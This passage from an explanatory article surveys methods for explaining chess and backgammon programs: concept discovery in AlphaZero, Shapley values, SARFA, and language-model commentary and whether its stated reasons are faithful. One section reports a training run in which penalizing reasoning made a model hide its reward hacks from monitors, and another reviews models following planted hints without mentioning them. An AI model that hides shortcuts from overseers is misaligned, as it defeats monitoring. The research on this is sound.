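Here z is the activations in each position, and the dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Of the vectors that met this condition, they took the one with the smallest total weight. For concepts that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

This produced many vectors, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They worked only with positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move. They then tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of the network that seldom found AlphaZero's move in positions that illustrated the concept. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They also dropped the 27.1% of the remaining concepts that were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, which left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original concepts.

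Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in an experiment. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
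| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply at least 0.3 if each concept is treated as one measurement. The gain is still probably not due to chance, though it is less certain than the published standard error implies.

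It is harder to tell what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues found that the concept puzzles taught the earlier network better than random positions from AlphaZero's games did. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters, who may simply have learned to expect strange moves. They acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players of this strength already look for unobvious ideas.

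In one puzzle, the grandmaster played the natural 9 Be3. AlphaZero preferred 9 Bg5, which provokes Black to push a pawn to h6 before the bishop retreats to e3. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White then stands better because Black's king is exposed with the pawn on h6, but would be lost without that pawn move. A player can follow this reason on the board, as they would any annotator's variation.

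The concept had no name, and the grandmasters saw only positions and moves. Schut and colleagues describe one concept only roughly, as maneuvers that span the whole board, and warn that such descriptions oversimplify. Their method can therefore teach a pattern without stating it, much as Michie's experts could teach by example what they could not put into words.

### Dividing a score among the pieces

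Other researchers divide the output among the inputs, which already have names, so they don't have to search for concepts. In chess, the inputs are the pieces. A common method is the Shapley value, which was developed in game theory to split a group's earnings among its members.

A backgammon example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose a program scores a position according to whether White has a blockade and whether Black has a piece far back on the board:

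| Present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Blockade only | 10 |
| Black piece far back only | 4 |
| Both | 30 |

The two together are worth more than the sum of their separate values, because the blockade traps the piece. How much credit each gets depends on which one the program adds first:

| Order | Credit to the blockade | Credit to the piece |
|---|---|---|
| Blockade first | 10 | 20 |
| Piece first | 26 | 4 |
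| Average (Shapley value) | 18 | 12 |

The Shapley values always add up to the difference between the full score and the starting score, here 30. The same averaging could divide a change in QBKG's score between a concept and its changing coefficient. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than i. Here f is the program's score, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factor in front is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

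A simpler method is to remove one feature and see how far the score falls. *PAWN* (2026) defines the value of a chess piece as the engine's evaluation with the piece minus its evaluation without it. In the backgammon example, this method gives 26 for the blockade and 20 for the piece, which add up to 46 because both figures include the whole benefit of the combination. But each figure is the amount the score would fall without that feature, whereas the 18 points in the Shapley calculation are an average over different positions and not the effect of any single change.

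*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) calculates Shapley values for the pieces in Stockfish 17.1's evaluations. Spinnato first converted each evaluation into a probability that White would win. A board with only the two kings counts as 0.5, and the values of the other pieces add up to the difference between 0.5 and the position's probability. Thirty pieces besides the kings can form over a billion sets, so he evaluated a sample of at most 10,000 per position.

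In one of Spinnato's examples, a white rook is worth 0.56 to its side, while a black rook hemmed in by pawns is worth only 0.32. In another, a white pawn on f4 counts in Black's favor because it blocks checkmates White could otherwise give. Spinnato also compared Stockfish with Leela, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero. Both rated White as better in a position from a 2018 game, but Stockfish valued a white rook much more highly than a black queen, while Leela rated them about equally.

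Many of the boards used in these averages could never arise from the position being explained. If removing pieces made a board illegal, Spinnato switched the side to move, and if it was still illegal, he scored it as a draw. He warns that a piece's Shapley value is not how much the evaluation would change if that piece were removed. Shapley values also explain the evaluation of a position, not the choice of a move.

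*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) shows two limits that matter for game-playing agents in general. Dividing up a program's estimate of its prospects explains the estimate, but not how the program behaves or how well it does. Its decisions can be explained by dividing up its move probabilities, but this doesn't explain how successful those decisions are. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) therefore sets up separate calculations for behavior and expected results.

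### Which pieces matter for this move?

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, came closer to QBKG's question with a method called SARFA. It removes one piece at a time and measures how much the chosen move loses relative to the other legal moves. To do this, it converts the engine's scores Q into shares that add up to 1:

share of the chosen move = e^Q(chosen) / sum of e^Q over all moves

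With only two legal moves and invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Board | Chosen move | Other move | Share of the chosen move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Without White's queen | −6 | −8 | 0.88 |
| Without White's knight | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |

Removing the queen hurts White badly, but it hurts both moves equally, so the queen does not count as a reason for the choice. Removing the knight reverses the preference, and the share falls by 0.61. QBKG likewise left out whatever two moves had in common. When there are more moves, SARFA also lowers a piece's score if removing it mainly changes how the other moves compare with each other.

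Puri and colleagues showed 15 puzzles to 40 experienced players, either plain or with the important pieces highlighted by one of three methods:

| Highlighting | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Method of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Method of Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

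Highlighting the wrong pieces was worse than highlighting none. Puri and colleagues describe the last method as marginally better than no highlighting, but this is inconsistent with their figures. SARFA also helped partly by giving players a hint, since Stockfish had already found a move and the highlighting pointed to the pieces involved. The study did not test whether players understood why the move worked or solved later puzzles better without help.

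### What the newer methods gain and lose

| Method | Who names the concepts | Evidence that they affect the choice | Does it explain why this move and not that one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| QBKG | Its builders | Each concept contributes to the total that ranks the moves | Yes, in words, but it can omit important differences |
| Probes (McGrath and colleagues) | The researchers | Correlation only | No |
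| New concepts (Schut and colleagues) | Nobody | A direct test, but only on themes that already had names | It compares chosen and rejected lines but gives examples instead of a stated reason |
| Shapley values (Spinnato) | The pieces already have names | Removing pieces changes the evaluation, not necessarily the choice | No |
| SARFA (Puri and colleagues) | The pieces already have names | Removing a piece can change the preferred move | Partly, by showing which pieces matter but not why |

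QBKG's advantage is that the concepts it named in its explanations were also the terms of its calculation. The newer methods work on much stronger players, but researchers have to establish by experiment that the player uses the concepts named. Highlighting a knight doesn't show whether it defends a piece, attacks one or blocks a line, which CAPS-II's functions would have recorded.

A name chosen by hand can mislead, because the formula may not measure what the name suggests. Stockfish 8's "material" score includes adjustments for the position as well as a count of the pieces. Its "threats" score combines the threats on the board with a programmer's opinion of how much each is worth. McGrath and colleagues point out that when a probe predicts such a score badly, the network may have missed the threats or may value them differently. A player who reads "better threats" in an engine's explanation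 faces the same uncertainty. The Ljubljana tutor had to correct a misleading name of this kind, Crafty's bad-bishop score.

Tesauro and Sejnowski traced a bad backgammon play to an input that did not distinguish making a new point from adding a piece to a point White already held. For each point on the board, one input unit switched on whenever a move changed the number of white pieces there and left at least two. Making White's 5 point is so valuable that the unit for that point acquired a large positive weight in training. As a result, the network added extra pieces to the 5 point after it was made, and in one position it did this instead of placing a piece where it could help make another point. An explanation that reported this unit as "makes the 5 point" would have been false, even though it named the input that favored the play.

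Tesauro and Sejnowski gave the two ideas separate units. The network then chose the play that most people would make in that position, and its overall performance improved significantly. They could fix the fault because they had designed the input that mixed the two ideas and knew exactly when it switched on. If a hidden unit had mixed them instead, they would first have had to work out what it measured.

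## Commentary written by language models

QBKG calculated numbers to choose its moves, but translating them into English was difficult. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, can easily produce fluent English. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) used a language model to rate the fluency of five models' chess explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that had lost all 32 of its test games scored 4.94, while the strongest player received the lowest score, 4.45. Fluent prose is therefore no evidence that a model's reasons are correct or that they had anything to do with the move.

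Some programs use a chess engine to evaluate the moves and a language model to write the comments. In others, the language model chooses the move and explains it. A comment on an engine's move can be wrong about the board or about what the engine found. A model that explains its own move can make the same mistakes, and it can also give reasons that are true but played no part in its choice.

### From forum posts to engine signals

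In 2018 Harsh Jhamtani and colleagues trained a program on comments from an online forum where members annotate chess games move by move. *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (Lee, Wu and colleagues, 2022) quotes some of its output, including "I hit his knight", "A good move" and "better was to develop the knight to the rook". The program reproduced both the style of the forum comments and the judgement of the players who wrote them, who were often weak.

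Lee and colleagues kept the forum data but took the judgements from an engine:

1. They collected 373,919 comments, each with its position and move.
2. They trained other models to label each comment with tags, such as the grade it gave the move and any better move it suggested.
3. They trained a language model to write the comment from the position, the move and the tags.
4. For a new move, they took the grade and the suggested move from the engine Leela.

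The grade came from the winning probability that the move gave up, sorted into Chess.com's ranges, so it described the move as a whole.

Paid judges who had passed a chess test preferred the new comments to those of the 2018 program in 72% to 75% of samples. It is doubtful how much the engine contributed to this gain, because the new comments won only 54% to 59% of the time against a version of the same model that saw the board but no tags. With 100 samples per comparison, none of those win rates is clearly different from an even split.

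The tags also gave the model a move's grade but not the reason for it. In one sample, the model correctly called a move good but then falsely added that White "can't move an R on the open file". Fritz's verbose mode stopped after printing its grade, whereas a language model keeps writing after it has used all the engine's information. Lee and colleagues sorted comments into six types and worked on three: describing a move, grading it and comparing it with others. They did not work on comments that explain the plan behind a move.

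*Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) supplied some of the missing reasons, in the form of concepts extracted from a chess engine's network, much as McGrath and colleagues' probes had done. Its example is a move of Black's queen to d3:

| Writer | Main claim about the move | Marked as wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| The 2018 program | The queen goes to a safe square | No |
| GPT-4o | It avoids exchanges | Yes |
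| GPT-4o with the engine's analysis | It threatens to take a rook with check | Yes |
| GPT-4o with the analysis and three concepts | It supports the advance of the pawn on c3 | No |

The last comment is specific and correct. But the human annotator gave a different reason, that exchanging rooks would help Black attack White's king. None of the four comments includes this reason, although the safety of White's king was one of the three concepts GPT-4o received.

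Human comments are a poor standard too. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) describes a set of about 25,000 annotations from chess books and websites. The researchers discarded annotations that were vague or contradicted an engine, for instance by praising a blunder, which left 10,000. They split each of these into single claims and trained a model to list its claims before writing the prose. Like QBKG, this model selects what to mention before phrasing it. However, its claims imitate those of human annotators, so they need not match what any engine measured.

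Language models also have difficulty deciding which moves deserve a comment. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) reports that GPT-5 wrote two or three sentences about every move, whether it was routine or a critical sacrifice. A model linked to an engine wrote more when the engine's score changed sharply, but it overemphasized changes of 0.1 to 0.3 pawns, which human commentators ignore, and overlooked sacrifices and quiet winning moves that barely changed the score.

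### Checking a comment claim by claim

Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, gave language models a position and a move and asked them to explain the move to a club player. In one condition a model could first call chess tools, which list legal moves, report what a piece attacks or ask the engine Stockfish for a score. In the other it had only the position and the move. The researchers then checked each comment in four steps:

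1. A language model splits the comment into claims, and each claim into separate facts.
2. A judge, GPT-5.4, uses chess tools to test the facts. A claim passes only if all its facts are true.
3. The judge counts how many ideas from an expert's annotation the comment covers.
4. It compares the comment's verdict on the move with the engine's.

One comment described a queen move to e4 as centralizing the queen, attacking a bishop on b4 and preparing an invasion along the e-file. A check with the tools confirmed that the queen was now in the center, but the queen did not attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocked the file.

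| Model | Tools | False facts | Expert ideas covered | Score for spotting bad moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | 22.0% | 44.6% | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 9.2% | 44.0% | 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 20.8% | 45.3% | 22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 13.4% | 58.3% | 93.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 10.0% | 58.2% | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 6.7% | 48.2% | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 36.7% | 30.1% | 23.9 |
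| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 14.6% | 53.2% | 83.9 |

The score in the last column is 100 if a model criticizes every bad move and no good one. Plain accuracy would have been misleading because 224 of the 265 moves were sound, so a commentator who praised every move would have been right 84.5% of the time. Gemini covered fewer expert ideas with tools than without them because it ran out of tool calls and wrote nothing about 29.8% of the positions. Those positions include every bad move it missed with tools. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, so the exact percentages may already be out of date.

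With tools, GPT-5.4 almost always correctly judged whether a move was bad, but it covered no more of the experts' ideas than it did without them. The engine could supply the evaluation and the facts, but the model still had to select the facts that explained the move. Choosing the best model's comment for each position would have covered 83.1% of the experts' ideas, so the models were leaving out different ideas.

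Hebbar and colleagues also tested an older grading method from *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, in which a language model gives each comment an overall mark with the help of a reference comment and an engine's analysis. This method rated 96.9% of the comments GPT-5.4 wrote without tools as highly relevant, and it gave the same percentage for those in which at least half the facts were false. The researchers' own judge is better but imperfect. Experienced players agreed with 83% to 94% of its rejections but with only 14% to 57% of its approvals, so the true error rates may be higher than those in the table.

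Even a comment that passes every check may not describe why the engine chose the move. Stockfish now scores positions with a neural network, and the score isn't divided into named terms. When Stockfish chooses a quiet move, the language model can repeat the score and the best line, but it has to work out the reasons itself. Its explanation is therefore reconstructive, although the facts in it are checked.

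### A model that picks its own moves

Bhaskar and colleagues built a model, QUEEN, that plays and explains. They connected a small language model to Leela's network, so that it can draw on Leela's activations while it writes. QUEEN's answer contains a prose analysis, a recommended move, the line it expects and an evaluation. They compared it with four other language models, using Elo ratings, the usual scale of playing strength in chess:

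| Model | Rating | Correct use of chess concepts (1–5) | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1-4B | Lost every game | 2.16 | 4.94 |

The median grandmaster is rated 2730 on the same scale, so QUEEN plays nearly as well as a typical grandmaster. But it describes positions less accurately than models it would easily beat. GPT-5.6-Sol was also the judge and gave itself the highest marks for concepts and fluency, so the gap may be exaggerated, but it is real. In one published example, QUEEN describes a black knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", though knights start on b8 and g8.

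QUEEN's training helps explain how good moves can come with faulty reasons. QUEEN analyzes the positions after three candidate moves, another language model merges the three analyses into one explanation of the original position, and QUEEN trains on the result. The merging model must recommend the move with the best score, and its instructions include "Do not override this arithmetic rule using the prose". In these training examples, then, the merging model chose the move by its score and fitted the reasons to that choice.

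Bhaskar and colleagues worried that QUEEN might copy Leela's move and make up an explanation for it. They tested QUEEN on 1,000 positions that each had at least five good moves, and its move differed from Leela's in 53.8% of them. This rules out simple copying, but QUEEN could still choose a move of its own before it writes any reasons.

### Did the stated reasons produce the move?

A language model can choose a move without writing any reasons. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) mentions an old OpenAI model that reached a rating of about 1700 by outputting only moves. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the text may help produce the answer or merely accompany it.

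*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for faithful reasoning. The text must be sufficient to determine the answer, complete in that it contains everything in the question that affected the answer, and necessary in that changing the text changes the answer. QBKG's commentary was incomplete whenever it omitted a difference below the threshold. It was not necessary either, because QBKG had ranked the moves before it produced any English. But the program computed both the commentary and the choice from the same numbers. A language model's text and answer are not guaranteed to be connected in this way, so researchers have to test whether the text affected the answer.

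In one common test, researchers plant a hint in the question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models often followed the hint without mentioning it. It also cites evidence that models can keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Other studies it reviews found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer.

For chess, Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, took explanations that GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, had written for its own moves in endgame puzzles. Parfenova removed every mention of the move and asked two other models to guess it. On 50 of the puzzles, they guessed correctly this often:

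| What the guessing model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Board and explanation, move removed | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and an explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Board and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Explanations that didn't name the move hardly helped the models guess it. But this test is hard for any explanation to pass. "Better at blocking but less safe" could be a faithful comment from QBKG and still fit a dozen plays. The guessing models were also weak at chess and often failed to return a readable move. Parfenova treats the guessing rate as indirect evidence about faithfulness, which seems right.

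In another of Parfenova's results, fitting chess terms made explanations easier to follow without making the moves more reliable. In pawn endings, GPT-4.1-mini, now acting as the guesser, recovered the move from 54.8% of explanations that named an idea suited to these positions, such as a passed pawn, against 25.9% of the rest. The moves themselves were hardly better, with 14.0% correct against 11.1%. In rook endings, explanations with fitting ideas accompanied slightly worse moves.

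Training affects how well a model's reasoning matches its move. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a small model on single best moves, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The model played well, but its reasoning often did not fit the move it chose. When they trained it instead on lines of four to six half-moves ending in a score, it played about as well and its reasoning stayed consistent. The mismatch probably arose because the first version had learned to go straight to the move and made little use of the text in between. Even consistent reasoning may not be faithful, since it can lead to the chosen move without describing how the model chose it.

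*TriEx* (2026) compared the reasons models gave for their moves in a poker-like card game with the odds and with what the models did. Rationalized explanations, which included implausible justifications as well as contradictions and omissions, became much more common once there were shared cards on the table and a longer history of betting. But an implausible justification can accurately report why a move was chosen. For example, the backgammon function overvalued keeping pieces off the lowest points, and a faithful explanation of its moves would have included that error. Part of the increase may therefore be due to worse play rather than less faithful reporting.

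*Position* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which the tester changes the factor that the model called decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. Subtraction is enough for an evaluation like QBKG's, as it was for containment in the 5-1 position, but with a language model the tester has to construct a new position and run the model again. Moving one piece to remove a threat may also open a line or weaken a king, so a changed answer can have several causes.

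### A penalty on the written reasoning

Training can also teach a model to leave things out. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, earns a good grade without doing the task as intended. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

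Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, states that words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The 61% refers to words, not shortcuts. If shortcuts increased by the same 26% as signs of hacking, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, which is still most of the total.

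In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and was not part of any production model. Google cites it to illustrate why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Similarly, penalizing a chess model for giving poor reasons might teach it to write better ones without changing how it picks its moves.

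### Reporting from an explicit evaluation

Bhaskar and colleagues also used a method close to QBKG's for one version of QUEEN, generating the first training explanations with a program instead of a large language model. For each move, the program calculates the change in hand-made features such as pawn structure, mobility and king safety. It ranks the changes by how much they contribute to the evaluation and describes up to three of them with sentence templates. For example, it describes a knight move to f6 as centralizing the knight, leaving an enemy pawn undefended and giving the knight more scope. After the fourth round of training, this version was rated 2497 and the original QUEEN 2346.

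Stockfish's neural network scored the positions during the search, and these hand-made features only supplied the words for the commentary. The program could therefore name a feature that had no influence on its preference. The trained model then wrote freely, without the feature list. In a published example, it describes a bishop on d6 as "on the long diagonal", which does not pass through d6.

A builder who wanted QBKG's properties back would have to keep the evaluation in use when the program writes:

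| Property of QBKG | What a language model would need |
|---|---|
| The concepts it names also rank the moves | An explicit evaluation that picks the move |
| It compares two particular moves | The differences between those moves, calculated by the program |
| Its adverbs reflect the size of a difference | Significance classes supplied with the differences |
| Removing a concept shows whether it mattered | Access to the evaluation, since the text alone cannot show this |

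Such a system could improve on QBKG's English. In the 6-1 position, the program could give the language model every difference, including those below the threshold, together with the coefficient on safety. The model could then write that Move 2 is much safer on the next roll but that being hit would do White little harm, instead of claiming that Move 2 had nothing to recommend it. A second program could compare each claim with the list of differences and reject any that was not on it. This would be easier than checking claims about chess in general, because the list is short and complete.

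The language model would still have to choose well from the list, which Hebbar and colleagues found difficult even for models with correct facts. The builder would probably also have to accept weaker play, since the best chess engines have replaced hand-made evaluations with neural networks. If he used a neural engine to choose moves and the explicit evaluation only for commentary, the program could at least compare their rankings. When the explicit evaluation ranked a different move first, its reasons could not explain the engine's choice, and this would have to be stated in the commentary.
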